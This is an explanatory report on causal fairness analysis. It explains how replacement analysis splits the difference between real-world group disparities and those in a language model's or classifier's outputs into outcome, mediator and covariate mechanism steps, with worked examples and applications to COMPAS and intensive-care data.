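# Tracing a model's group disparities to its outcome, mediator and covariate mechanisms by replacing them one at a time

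## Group gaps, causal pathways and mechanisms

Replacement analysis is a method for explaining why the gap between demographic groups in an AI model's picture of a population differs from the actual gap. It belongs to causal fairness, a branch of statistics and machine learning that traces differences between groups to the processes that produce them.

In a 2023 US health survey, diabetes was about 3 percentage points more common among Black and Hispanic adults than among White adults. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, had Qwen 3.5 27B, a language model with downloadable weights, write short stories about American adults. In these stories, diabetes was almost 10 points less common among Black and Hispanic characters than among White ones. Comparing the two gaps does not show whether the reversal comes from how the model connects race with diabetes,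 from the incomes and exercise habits it gives characters of each race, or from the characters' ages, since diabetes is more common among older people.

### Structural causal models

The analysis is based on a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with one rule for each. The rule computes the variable's value from its direct causes and from randomness that stands for everything the list leaves out. The rule and its randomness together are the variable's mechanism. Running all the rules once, in causal order, generates the values for one person, and repeating this generates a population.

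The model is causal because an analyst can replace one rule and leave the others unchanged. Setting a variable X to a fixed value x in this way is called an intervention. Y_x is the value that another variable Y then takes for a given person, with that person's random inputs held fixed.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, illustrate the idea with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, when men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. Their simplified model has three variables: gender, department and admission. Half the applicants are women. Women apply to a science department with probability 0.5 and men with probability 0.7. The university admits 10 percent of arts and humanities applicants and 80 percent of science applicants, regardless of gender. The model's overall admission rates are therefore 59 percent for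 men and 45 percent for women, which reproduces the 14-point gap.

If the first two rules stay the same but the third changes, so that the university ignores the department and admits 10 percent of women and 24 percent of men, the gap is again 14 points. Admission decisions are now based only on gender, which the original rule did not use. No amount of data on admission rates by gender could distinguish the two cases, so any explanation of a gap needs some assumptions about which variables can cause which.

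### The standard fairness model

Specifying the causal relation between every pair of variables is hard, and in most applications nobody knows enough to do it. In *Fairness in Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2017) proposed a template that requires less causal knowledge. The template, now known as the standard fairness model, sorts all variables into four groups.

Plečko's study of marijuana use shows how variables are sorted into these roles. The protected attribute X is race, coded as x0 for White and x1 for minority (Black or Hispanic). The covariates Z are age and sex, which are correlated with race in the survey but are not effects of it. For example, the minority adults in the survey are younger on average, but not because of their race. The mediators W are education and income, which race may affect and which may in turn affect the outcome. The outcome Y is whether the person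 smokes marijuana monthly.

Three mechanisms generate these variables. The covariate mechanism, f_XZ, produces race, age and sex together. The mediator mechanism, f_W, produces education and income from race, age and sex. The outcome mechanism, f_Y, produces marijuana use from all the others.

The template does not specify how the variables within a group relate to one another, so an analyst need not decide whether education drives income. But it assumes that no unmeasured factor influences two of the groups, apart from whatever links X to Z. This assumption would fail if the neighbourhood people grew up in shaped both their income and their marijuana use, and the survey did not record it. The template also treats race as something that can have effects, which some philosophers and social scientists dispute.

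How much of a gap is attributed to each mechanism depends heavily on which variables are treated as covariates and which as mediators. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) analyses the gap in low income between women and men in a well-known US census dataset. With education as the covariate and weekly hours as the mediator, the direct path from gender to income accounted for about 16 of the 19 points. With relationship status and native country as covariates, and hours and occupation as mediators, the direct effect fell to minus half a point and the covariates accounted for 97 percent of the gap. The software produced both results without a warning, although the second choice of covariates looks doubtful, since relationship status includes the categories "husband" and "wife" and can hardly count as background to gender.

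### The total gap and its three effects

The total gap, which papers in this field call total variation (TV), is the mean of Y in group x1 minus its mean in group x0. In the standard fairness model, it has three possible sources. For example, when the groups are defined by race and Y is marijuana use, race may have a direct effect on use, by any route that bypasses the measured mediators. It may also have an indirect effect, by affecting education and income, which then affect use. Finally, there may be a spurious effect, because the two groups may differ in age and sex, which matter for marijuana use whatever effect race has.

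The term "spurious" is misleading, because the disparity it describes can be real. Zhang and Bareinboim imagine a company that hires only on education, in a society where educated people are less often religious. The company hires believers and non-believers at very different rates, but the whole gap is spurious in the technical sense because religion doesn't influence the decision, directly or indirectly.

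Separating the direct effect from the indirect one requires a nested counterfactual, the value Y would have if X were x1 but W stayed as it would be under x0. This is written Y_{x1, W_x0}. For a White person in the survey, f_W first produces the education and income this person has as a White person. Then f_Y receives those values and the person's age and sex, but with "minority" in place of "White". Comparing the result with the person's marijuana use as a White person isolates the direct effect.

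*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) takes this construction from discrimination law. A US appeals court had described the central question as whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Pearl interprets "the same" as the level each mediator would naturally have had, rather than one fixed level for everybody. The choice matters if, for example, a drug works only together with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only for the headaches the drug causes. The drug has no direct effect if aspirin is held at this patient's untreated level, which is none, but it does have one if everyone is made to take aspirin.

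Nobody can observe the same person under both values of X, so the nested counterfactual is never directly visible. Under the assumptions of the standard fairness model, however, its average follows from ordinary conditional frequencies:

m(a, b, c) = Σ over z and w of E[Y | X = a, z, w] × P(w | X = b, z) × P(z | X = c)

Here a is the value of X that the outcome mechanism receives, b is the value that the mediator mechanism receives, and c is the group whose covariates enter the calculation. Changing a, b and c from x0 to x1 one at a time gives four averages.

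| Average | Race given to f_Y (a) | Race given to f_W (b) | Group supplying age and sex (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | White | White | White |
| B | Minority | White | White |
| C | Minority | Minority | White |
| D | Minority | Minority | Minority |

A is the rate of marijuana use among White adults, and D is the rate among minority adults. The direct effect is B − A, the indirect effect is C − B, and the spurious effect is D − C. Adding the three cancels B and C and leaves D − A, the total gap. In the 2023 survey, Plečko estimates a direct effect of −3.8 points (95 percent margin 1.8), an indirect effect of +0.2 (margin 0.7) and a spurious effect of +1.8 (margin 1.0). They sum to −1.8, so minority adults are slightly less likely than White adults to smoke marijuana monthly, and the gap would be wider if minority adults were not younger.

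The formulas in the literature look different because they usually measure the indirect and spurious effects in reverse, from x1 to x0, and subtract them. Plečko flips those two signs when reporting results. The rest of this report follows the same convention, so all three effects describe a move from x0 to x1, a positive number means the move raises Y, and the three effects add up to the total gap.

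Even with its sign flipped, the indirect effect can still differ from the one that many textbooks define, which keeps X at x0 on the direct path. Pearl shows that the two agree in linear models, because the effect of a change is always equal and opposite to the effect of reversing it. In other models they can differ widely. For example, suppose that in the Berkeley model, applying to a science department raises the chance of admission from 10 to 80 percent for men but does nothing for women. Then 10 percent of women and 59 percent of men get in, a gap of 49 points. The direct effect is 35 points, because half the women apply to science, and 45 percent of all women would get in if the university treated them as men. The indirect effect, with the university treating everybody as a man, is the remaining 14 points. If it were measured with the university treating everybody as a woman, it would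 be zero, because the choice of department doesn't affect women's chances, and the two effects would add up to 14 points less than the gap.

Berarducci and colleagues use the textbook version and average over the whole population, whereas Plečko averages over one group, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

### Pathways and mechanisms

The diabetes gap can now be split in the same way.

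| Effect on diabetes, in points | Survey | Stories by Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | +5.7 | −1.8 |
| Indirect (education, income, body mass index, exercise) | +2.7 | −6.3 |
| Spurious (age, sex) | −5.2 | −1.6 |
| Total gap (sum) | +3.2 | −9.7 |

The table divides the gap by pathway, so it does not answer the opening question, which was about mechanisms. The indirect effect has moved furthest, by 9 points, but we cannot conclude from this that the problem lies in the incomes and exercise habits that the model assigns.

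A pathway is a route from X to Y. An effect measures a pathway by changing the value of X in one position of the formula above (a, b or c) and holding the rest fixed. A mechanism generates a variable or group of variables, and it determines one of the three factors that the formula multiplies together (f_Y the first, f_W the second and f_XZ the third). Every effect contains all three factors, so changing any mechanism may change any effect. The direct effect, for instance, compares f_Y's results for the two races, but it averages that comparison over the education and income that f_W produces and the ages that f_XZ produces.

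Changing the mediator mechanism can change the direct effect, as in the Berkeley variant where science departments favour only men. The direct effect there was 35 points because half the women applied to science. If 80 percent of them had, it would have been 56 points (70 percent of 80), even though the university's admission rule had not changed.

In a fully linear model, however, the direct effect is a single coefficient in the rule for Y, as Zhang and Bareinboim show, so replacing the mediator mechanism f_W cannot change it. Replacing f_W can change the direct effect only where race matters more at some levels of education or income than at others.

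Language models do seem to produce such cases. In one of Plečko's tests, Google's Gemma 3 27B supplied the education, income and marijuana use of people whose race, age and sex came from the survey. The spurious effect rose from +1.8 to +6.7 points, with a margin of 3.2. The model had changed how age and sex were related to education, income and marijuana use, but not people's ages, on which one would expect a spurious effect to depend.

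To find which mechanism is responsible for a changed gap, one must swap the mechanisms themselves and recompute all three effects after each swap, as replacement analysis does.

### What a classifier supplies and what a generative model supplies

Replacing mechanisms one at a time is hardly necessary for an ordinary classifier, because it supplies only one of them. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, describe a company that trains a system on past hiring decisions and then uses it to choose among new applicants. In one version, the system receives each applicant's gender and whether the applicant has a PhD, and outputs only a prediction. How many women apply, and how many of them hold PhDs, are fixed by the applicant data. The classifier therefore supplies its own f_Y but inherits f_W and f_XZ from the world. If its predictions show a different gap from the real outcomes, only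 f_Y can account for the difference.

A generative model has no such fixed division between inputs and outputs. One of Plečko's prompts asks for a story about a 24-year-old White woman "mentioning their education, income, and whether they smoke marijuana every month". A typical reply introduces Sophia, who has a bachelor's degree in environmental science, earns $30,000 to $39,999 at an outdoor-gear shop and smokes monthly with friends. The prompt fixed her race, sex and age, and the model generated the rest, so it supplied both f_W and f_Y. If the prompt had also given her education and income, the model would have supplied only f_Y, as a classifier does. If it had asked only for a story about an adult in the United States, the model would have supplied all three mechanisms, and so would also have determined how many characters are White and how old they are. *Causally Fair Generation with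 Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) describes a model as implicitly supplying a separate generation mechanism for each attribute that a prompt requests.

Okanović and colleagues assume that, for a fixed model, prompt and set of sampling parameters, the attributes in the output follow the distribution that a structural causal model of this kind would induce. A model's internal mechanism is implicit in this sense. It is a conditional distribution that the model behaves as if it followed, and nobody has looked inside Qwen or Gemma and found a component that assigns incomes. The model's f_Y amounts to statements such as "of the 24-year-old White women with a bachelor's degree and this income in the stories, a certain share smoke marijuana monthly". The analyst supplies the causal diagram, which relates variables that describe people. Studies of the network's activations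 address the separate question of how it computes its answers.

This reading is modest enough to test from outputs alone, but it ties every result to the conditions under which the model produced those outputs. If the prompt or sampling temperature changes, the same network may behave as if it had a different f_W. The framework also covers only requests that run in causal order, from race and age towards income and marijuana use. People often ask language models for the reverse, such as guessing a person's sex from a salary, and Plečko leaves such requests to later work.

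## What replacing mechanisms one at a time measures

Replacement analysis treats the real survey population and the language model's population as two versions of one structural causal model. They share a causal diagram, but their outcome, mediator and covariate mechanisms may differ. Replacing the survey population's mechanisms with the language model's, one at a time, turns the first population into the second in three steps. At each step, the analyst attributes any change in the effects to the mechanism just replaced.

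### The selector

The switch is called a selector and written S. The idea is older than its use in generative AI. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) uses selectors to compare two populations that share a causal diagram and work out whether a causal finding from one carries over to the other. A selector has an arrow into each variable whose rule or distribution of randomness may differ between the two populations. Leaving the arrow out assumes that both populations generate the variable in the same way.

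For a generative model, Plečko draws arrows from the selector into every part of the diagram, because the model may generate any variable differently from how the world does. An ordinary classifier needs only the arrow into the outcome, so its mediator and covariate steps are zero by construction.

Okanović and colleagues give each mechanism its own selector, which picks both the function and the distribution of its noise. Suppose people in both populations fall ill whenever their exposure to a germ exceeds their resistance, and nobody records resistance, so it counts as noise. If the model's characters have lower resistance, more of them fall ill under the same function. Data on who falls ill cannot distinguish a changed function from changed noise, but the analysis doesn't need this distinction because it uses only the resulting frequencies.

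The noise terms of different mechanisms must be independent. Otherwise, a hidden factor such as family wealth might affect both income and illness. Replacing the income mechanism would then also remove this hidden link between the two, and part of the change in the gap would come from its removal, whatever incomes the model assigned.

Mixing mechanisms from two sources makes sense only if each can change without changing the others. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) call this property autonomy and rely on it in *Why did the distribution change?* to explain shifts in business figures such as a retailer's inventory. Their procedure replaces old mechanisms with new ones one at a time, much as Plečko's does. For a language model, autonomy means that the share of marijuana users among people of a given race, age, sex, education and income is the same whether the prompt supplied the education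 and income or the model made them up earlier in the story. If the two shares differ, the mediator step also includes a change in the outcome mechanism.

Budhathoki and colleagues treat men and women as the two populations when they apply their procedure to the income difference between them. Plečko's two populations are the survey and the model's characters, and each contains both groups. Plečko's analysis therefore explains the difference between the group gap in the survey and the group gap among the model's characters.

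Plečko's selectors act on whole groups of variables. Education and income switch together, so a large mediator step does not show which of the two is responsible. In Okanović and colleagues' version, each selector acts on a single attribute, so an analyst could replace education first and income later. This requires a stronger causal assumption, because the analyst must put the mediators in causal order and assume that no hidden factor links them.

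### Four stages

Three switches with two positions each allow eight combinations. Plečko's analysis uses four of them, and the table shows them for the marijuana study.

| Stage | Race, age and sex | Education and income | Marijuana use | What the prompt supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Survey | Survey | Survey | No prompt |
| 1 | Survey | Survey | Model | Everything except marijuana use |
| 2 | Survey | Model | Model | Race, age and sex |
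| 3 | Model | Model | Model | A description of the population only |

The choice is mostly practical, because these four combinations need only real survey records and the model's own answers. In each of the other four, a real mechanism would have to act on values that the model made up. For example, to run the real outcome mechanism on the model's characters, the analyst would need to know how often real people with the same characteristics smoke marijuana. The survey may contain very few people with a given combination of race, age, sex, education and income, so the analyst would have to fit a statistical model to estimate those rates.

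In most such problems, analysts cannot sample any of the mixed populations. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hypothetical manufacturer whose net sales rose between 2022 and 2023, while its products, its competitors' prices and market conditions all changed. No sales figures exist for a year with competitors' prices as in 2023 and everything else as in 2022. In the paper's notation, each mixture is a string of zeros and ones, with one digit per mechanism, and only the all-zero and all-one strings correspond to observed data. A language model is easier to study in this respect, because analysts can run its mechanisms on real people's records.

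A mechanism's step contribution is the change in an effect when that mechanism is replaced. The change from stage 0 to stage 1 is the outcome step, from stage 1 to stage 2 the mediator step, and from stage 2 to stage 3 the covariate step.

These steps also have a practical meaning because the stages correspond to different kinds of request. The mediator step, for example, is how much the group gap changes when the model has to make up people's education and income instead of being given them.

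Replacing a mechanism can change the distribution of variables whose own mechanisms stay the same. At the covariate step, for example, the model may make the characters older. Their incomes then change too, because income depends on age, although the rule that assigns incomes is the same as at stage 2. The covariate step includes all such indirect changes. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues likewise define a contribution as the total effect of changing one mechanism, including its effects on downstream variables.

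### The theorem

At every stage, the direct, indirect and spurious effects add up to that stage's total gap, because the decomposition that Plečko and Bareinboim proved for a single population applies to each stage separately. Write DE₀ for the direct effect at stage 0, DE₁ for the direct effect at stage 1, and so on, with IE and SE for the indirect and spurious effects. Subtracting the real gap from the model's gap gives

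model's gap − real gap = (DE₃ − DE₀) + (IE₃ − IE₀) + (SE₃ − SE₀)

Plečko's theorem adds that each bracket splits again, by mechanism. For the direct effect,

DE₃ − DE₀ = (DE₁ − DE₀) + (DE₂ − DE₁) + (DE₃ − DE₂)

The three brackets on the right are the outcome, mediator and covariate steps. In this telescoping sum, DE₁ and DE₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, which proves the equation. The same argument works for the indirect and spurious effects.

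The result is a grid of nine numbers, with a row for each pathway and a column for each mechanism. Each row adds up to the change in that pathway's effect between the real world and the model. Each column adds up to the change in the total gap from replacing that mechanism, and all nine numbers add up to the difference between the model's gap and the real one.

The cancellation does not depend on any causal assumption and would hold even if DE₁ and DE₂ were random numbers. If an analyst mistook a mediator for a covariate, or left out an important common cause, the nine numbers would change but still add up exactly. Checking the sum can therefore catch arithmetic mistakes, but an exact sum is not evidence that the attribution is right.

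Some contributions can be negative, and one can be larger than the entire difference between the model's gap and the real gap, so they can't be read as shares of a whole. The two gaps can also be equal while several large contributions cancel out. Any attribution of this kind also depends on the order of replacement because, as Budhathoki and colleagues point out, the effect of replacing one mechanism depends on which others have already changed.

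### The identification formula

The theorem says how to combine the effects, but the analyst still has to compute them from data. Each effect is a difference between two averages, which the formula m(a, b, c) gave for a single population. Plečko's version adds a choice of environment to each factor:

Σ over z and w of P^{s_y}(y | x_y, z, w) × P^{s_w}(w | x_w, z) × P^{s_z}(z | x_z)

Here x_y, x_w and x_z are the groups previously called a, b and c, and the superscripts are the positions of the three switches. If s_y is "model" and the other two switches are "real", the analyst takes the rates of marijuana use from the model's answers and the other two sets of frequencies from the survey.

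To measure the direct effect at stage 1, the analyst takes each combination of age, sex, education and income found among the survey's White respondents. For each combination, the analyst finds the model's rate of marijuana use for minority people and for White people. The direct effect is the average difference between the two rates, weighted by how common each combination is among the White respondents.

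Ordinary frequencies are enough to calculate what the outcome rate would be for members of group x_z of a particular age and sex if f_W gave them the education and income they would have in group x_w, and f_Y determined their outcomes as if they belonged to group x_y. Because the noise in f_W is independent of the noise in f_Y, their hypothetical education and income carry no information about the chance factors that enter f_Y. Among people of that age and sex, we can therefore multiply the outcome rate in group x_y at each combination w of education and income by the frequency of w in group x_w, then add up the products.

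These rates and frequencies still describe people of one race as if they belonged to another. But the standard fairness model assumes that, among people of the same age and sex, no unmeasured factor links race to education, income or marijuana use. We can therefore use the frequencies observed among people of the same age and sex who actually belong to the other group. Averaging over the ages and sexes in group x_z gives the formula.

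The data must contain people with each combination of characteristics that the calculation uses. Suppose a model gave a degree to every White character and to no minority character. Computing the direct effect at stage 2 would require the rate of marijuana use among minority characters with degrees, and the stories would contain none. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues call this requirement overlap and point out that a regression fitted without it has to extrapolate. A model with strongly stereotyped output might come close to violating overlap even where the survey does not.

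### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows what the steps measure. Let Y indicate illness and W indicate low income, with w = 1 for people with a low income and w = 0 for everyone else. There are no covariates. In reality, 40 percent of group x0 and 60 percent of group x1 have low incomes. In the model, the shares are 20 and 80 percent, so the model exaggerates the difference. The chance of illness is 0.1 + 0.2w in reality and 0.1 + 0.5w in the model, so the model also exaggerates the effect of low income.

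| Stage | Low income in x0 | Low income in x1 | Chance of illness | Ill in x0 | Ill in x1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 0.1 + 0.2w | 18% | 22% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 0.1 + 0.5w | 30% | 40% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.1 + 0.5w | 20% | 50% | 0.30 |

The gap grows from 4 to 10 to 30 percentage points. Replacing the outcome mechanism adds 6 points and replacing the mediator mechanism adds 20, which together make up the 26-point difference between the model's gap and the real one. Stage 3 has the same gap as stage 2 because, without covariates, f_XZ determines only how many people belong to each group, which doesn't affect the difference between the groups' averages.

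Neither rule for illness uses X, so the direct effect is zero at every stage and the whole gap is indirect. The gap equals the effect of a low income on illness times the difference between the groups' rates of low income: 0.2 × 0.2 at stage 0, 0.5 × 0.2 at stage 1 and 0.5 × 0.6 at stage 2. The outcome step is the change in the effect of a low income (0.3) times the real difference in rates (0.2). The mediator step is the change in the difference in rates (0.4) times the effect of a low income in the model (0.5).

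Labour economists use similar arithmetic in the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which dates from 1973. It divides a pay gap into one part due to differences in workers' characteristics and another due to differences in how employers reward those characteristics. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues describe the regression version of their method as essentially a generalisation of this decomposition to relationships of any shape.

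The mediator step of 20 points therefore depends on both the model's incomes and its outcome mechanism. Suppose the model gave everybody a 20 percent chance of illness regardless of income. The gap would fall from 4 points to zero at stage 1 and stay there. The mediator step would be zero, even though the model's incomes would be just as unrealistic. A small mediator step is therefore weak evidence that a model represents education or income accurately.

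A zero outcome step can be equally misleading. If the model's rule for illness were 0.3 + 0.2w, everyone's risk would be 20 points too high, but the gap would still be 4 points at stage 1. Replacement analysis would not detect this error because it measures only differences between groups.

The example's numbers also depend on its causal diagram. Suppose that illness depends on family wealth, which the survey does not record, and that income has no effect on illness. In group x0, the poorest 40 percent by wealth have a low income and a 30 percent chance of illness, while everyone else has a higher income and a 10 percent chance. In group x1, the same is true of the poorest 60 percent. The survey data would be the same as at stage 0, so the formula would again give a direct effect of zero and an indirect effect of 4 points. But the true direct effect would be 4 points and the true indirect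 effect zero, because raising people's incomes would not prevent any illness. The later steps would still add up to 26 points. Plečko and Bareinboim note that when an unmeasured factor affects both the mediator and the outcome, it can still be possible to compute the total effect from the data but not the indirect effect.

### When the mediator step moves the direct effect

In the worked example, replacing the model's incomes changed only the indirect effect, as one would expect of a mediator mechanism. Replacing a mediator mechanism can also change the direct effect, as the Berkeley variant showed, but only if group membership matters more at some values of the mediator than at others. Statisticians call this an interaction between X and W.

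Without covariates, the direct effect is

Σ over w of [P(Y = 1 | x1, w) − P(Y = 1 | x0, w)] × P(w | x0)

The bracketed term is the difference that group membership makes at a given income, and the formula averages it over the incomes in group x0. *Model-Robust Direct Effect Under Confounder-Mediator Ambiguity* (2026) contains a version of this formula with covariates. Without an interaction, the bracketed term is the same at every income, so its average is that same value and replacing f_W does not change the direct effect.

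Suppose the model's chance of illness is 0.1 + 0.3xw, where x is 0 for group x0 and 1 for group x1, and w is 1 for people with low incomes and 0 for everyone else. Changing x from 0 to 1 then raises the risk by 0.3 for people with low incomes and leaves it unchanged for everyone else, so the direct effect is 0.3 times the share of group x0 with low incomes. Stage 1 uses the real share, 0.4, which gives a direct effect of 0.12. Stage 2 replaces it with the model's share, 0.2, and the direct effect falls to 0.06.

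With the real world as before, the step contributions in percentage points are as follows.

| Effect | Outcome step | Mediator step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | +12 | −6 | +6 |
| Indirect | +2 | +12 | +14 |
| Total gap | +14 | +6 | +20 |

The −6 in the mediator column arises only because this outcome mechanism contains an interaction. The same change in incomes left the direct effect at zero when the model's rule was 0.1 + 0.5w. It would therefore be misleading to say that the model's incomes partly offset a bias in its outcome mechanism. The size of the contribution is proportional to the 0.3 in the rule for illness, and it depends only on the incomes in group x0. The model was just as wrong about group x1, giving low incomes to 80 percent instead of 60, but those incomes enter only the indirect effect.

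An analyst can look for such an interaction before replacing f_W. *Ratio-of-mediator-probability weighting for causal mediation analysis* (Linden, 2026) describes a measure that compares the direct effect under one group's mediator distribution with the direct effect under the other's. At stage 1 of the example, the direct effect is 12 points with the incomes of group x0 and 18 points with those of group x1, so the interaction is 6 points. A value far from zero suggests that the mediator step may change the direct effect. A value near zero is less informative, because the two groups may have similar incomes at stage 1 while the model's incomes are quite different from both.

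Interactions of this kind are probably common, because effects are measured as differences between probabilities. Suppose that belonging to group x1 doubles the risk of illness at every income, from 10 to 20 percent for people with higher incomes and from 20 to 40 percent for people with low incomes. Although the ratio is the same, the effect is 10 percentage points for people with higher incomes and 20 for people with low incomes. The direct effect therefore falls from 14 to 12 points when the share of people with low incomes in group x0 falls from 40 to 20 percent. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, generally produces such interactions even when the equation has no interaction term.

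With covariates in the diagram, similar conditions apply to the other effects. The table shows when each replacement can change each effect.

| Effect | Outcome step | Mediator step | Covariate step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Always possible | Only if the effect of race on the outcome varies with education or income | Only if the direct effect varies with age or sex |
| Indirect | Always possible | Always possible | Only if the indirect effect varies with age or sex |
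| Spurious | Always possible | Only if the new education and incomes shift the outcome by different amounts at different ages or for different sexes | Always possible |

A hiring example from Plečko and Bareinboim shows how large the covariate step can be for the direct effect. The company is 20 percentage points more likely to hire a man than an equally qualified woman among younger applicants, and 20 points more likely to hire the woman among older ones. About 59 percent of the women are younger applicants, so the direct effect for women is a 3.6-point advantage for men.

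Suppose a generative model reproduces the company's hiring rule and the applicants' qualifications perfectly, but makes 59 percent of the female applicants older. The outcome and mediator steps are then zero. At the covariate step, the direct effect goes from 3.6 points in favour of men to 3.6 points in favour of women. This 7.2-point change comes entirely from the ages of the women in the model's stories.

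## Studies of prediction models, where only the outcome mechanism changes

Before language models, research on causal fairness mostly dealt with systems that predict one outcome from a table of people's characteristics. A hospital's risk score, for example, takes a patient's age, diagnosis and test results from the medical record and returns a probability of death. Such a system supplies only the outcome mechanism, so any change in the gap comes from the outcome step. Plečko derives this as a corollary of the theorem on step contributions.

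The mediator and covariate steps are zero because the classifier scores people as the records describe them, which makes stages 1, 2 and 3 identical. The zeros are therefore not evidence that the classifier has learned anything correct about how diagnoses or test results arise.

The corollary holds only if the outcomes and the predictions cover the same people. If a company compares last year's hiring gap with the gap in its software's predictions for this year's applicants, the two may also differ because different people applied. Software that fills in missing incomes before scoring people also supplies part of the mediator mechanism.

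### What an optimal score inherits

Two years before Plečko's paper on generative models, Plecko and Bareinboim's *Mind the Gap* split this one remaining step, the prediction, into two operations. The system first computes a score, a probability between 0 and 1, and then compares it with a cutoff to reach a yes-or-no decision.

For each person, the optimal score, which has the smallest mean squared error, equals the real outcome rate among people with the same characteristics, E[Y | x, z, w]. The direct, indirect and spurious effects are all computed from averages, and this rate is the first factor in the formula for those averages. Replacing the outcome with the score therefore leaves every average unchanged, so the three effects on the score equal those on the real outcome.

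With an optimal score and no cutoff, the outcome step is therefore zero on every pathway, but the score can still be unfair. If managers discriminated in the past, an optimal score trained on their decisions reproduces that discrimination in full. The outcome step is still zero because the score and the baseline share the same bias.

### The margin complement

Plecko and Bareinboim use the example of a company that automates its hiring to show how much a cutoff can add to a disparity. In the past, managers hired 49 percent of women and 51 percent of men. The software's only input is each applicant's gender, so its optimal score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. The company hires everyone who scores at least one half, so it hires all the men and none of the women, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100.

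The paper defines the margin complement as a person's decision (1 or 0) minus their score. It is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for each man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for each woman. These values differ by 98 percentage points, and adding the 2 points already present in the managers' decisions gives the full 100.

The company gains very little accuracy in return. A cutoff at one half gives the most accurate yes-or-no predictions, and here they match the managers' decisions 51 percent of the time. If the company instead hired each applicant at random with a probability equal to their score, its decisions would match the managers' 50.02 percent of the time and the gap would stay at 2 points.

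The result also depends heavily on the cutoff, which can shrink a gap as well as widen it. At 0.48 the company would hire everybody and at 0.52 nobody, and in both cases the gap would disappear.

In this example the whole gap is direct, because there are no covariates or mediators. In general, each person's decision is the sum of their score and their margin complement, even when the analyst changes the person's group on only one pathway. Every effect on the decision is therefore the effect on the score plus the effect on the margin complement. If the score is optimal, the first part is the effect in the real world and the second is what the cutoff adds.

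An effect removed from the score can reappear in the decisions based on it. Suppose half the applicants of each gender have a degree. Among those with degrees, men score 0.6 and women 0.4, while among those without, men score 0.1 and women 0.3. The direct effect of gender on the score is zero because the two differences cancel. But if the company hires everyone who scores above 0.5, it hires half the men and none of the women, so the direct effect on the decision is 50 percentage points.

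Plecko and Bareinboim connect the split to US discrimination law, whose business necessity doctrine may allow an employer to use a characteristic that is relevant to the job even if it disadvantages one group. They propose a weak and a strong version. Under the weak version, a pathway's effect on the score must match its effect on the real outcome, and the cutoff may add no further effect. Under the strong version, the cutoff may add an effect of any size. If business necessity does not cover a pathway, its effects on the score and on the margin complement must both be zero. They argue that current doctrine leaves open whether a justified disparity in probabilities also justifies a larger disparity in decisions.

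### When the score is wrong

Because no trained model has an optimal score, an appendix to *Mind the Gap* adds a third part for each pathway, the effect on the actual score minus the effect on the optimal score. The table applies this to the hiring example with two invented sets of faulty scores. Contributions are in percentage points.

| Score for women | Score for men | Past decisions | Error in the score | Cutoff at one half | Gap in hiring |
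|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 2 | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 2 | 8 | 90 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In the second row, the software greatly exaggerates the difference between men and women, but no hiring decision changes. In the third row, its estimate for women is one point too high, which is enough to get every woman hired. This error's share of the split is only −1 point, although correcting it would bring back the 100-point gap. The cutoff's contribution falls from 98 to −1 even though the cutoff has not moved. The three parts always add up to the total, but none of them measures what would happen if the company fixed that part alone.

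Small errors matter so much here because every applicant is close to the cutoff. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) makes the general point that errors in an estimated probability can flip decisions near a cutoff. Its confidence intervals for gaps in decisions are valid only if few people have scores near the cutoff.

### Recidivism scores in Florida

One of the paper's applications is COMPAS, a commercial system from Northpointe that predicts whether people will reoffend. The data come from Broward County, Florida, and the news organisation ProPublica used them for its 2016 investigation of the system. The protected attribute is race, with White people as x0 and everyone else as x1. Age and gender are the covariates. The mediators are the number of juvenile offences, the number of prior offences and the degree of the charge, and the outcome is reoffending within two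 years.

Plecko and Bareinboim could not distinguish the direct effect of race on reoffending from zero, but its direct effect on Northpointe's score was statistically significant. The indirect effect was smaller for the score than for actual reoffending, and the spurious effects on the two did not differ significantly. The score therefore seems to have added a direct effect of race, while it weakened the effect that runs through criminal records.

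The evidence for an added direct effect is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the outcome step is the difference between the two direct effects, and that difference may not be significant even when one effect is significant and the other is not. A direct effect also does not prove that the software used race as an input, since it includes every route that bypasses the three recorded mediators. If Northpointe's score drew on other information that differs by race, the influence of that information would count as direct.

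The paper then applies a cutoff of 50 percent, which makes a pronounced contribution on all three pathways. In its fictional example, a court has accepted the indirect and spurious effects as business necessity but has not addressed cutoffs. That omission is plausible, and a court that approved only the score would not have approved the disparity in detentions.

### Intensive care in Boston

A second application uses MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In the paper's scenario, clinicians want to keep the highest-risk half of their patients in the most acute unit. The outcome combines death in hospital with a stay of more than ten days in intensive care. Black patients are coded x0 and White patients x1, so a positive effect means a higher value for White patients. The covariates are age, sex and chronic health. The mediators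 are the admission diagnosis, a score for organ failure, and measurements of lactate, blood oxygen and a liver enzyme.

The cutoff here is the median score rather than 0.5, so it selects half the patients regardless of how many are likely to die or have a long stay, as a hospital with a fixed number of beds might. The formula for the margin complement works for any cutoff.

The direct effects on the outcome and on the margin complement were both positive. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, White patients were more likely to die or have a long stay, and the cutoff widened this difference, so the system would select Black patients for acute care less often. The cutoff's contribution was large for only a small minority of patients, as one would expect, because changing a patient's race can change the decision only if it moves the score across the cutoff.

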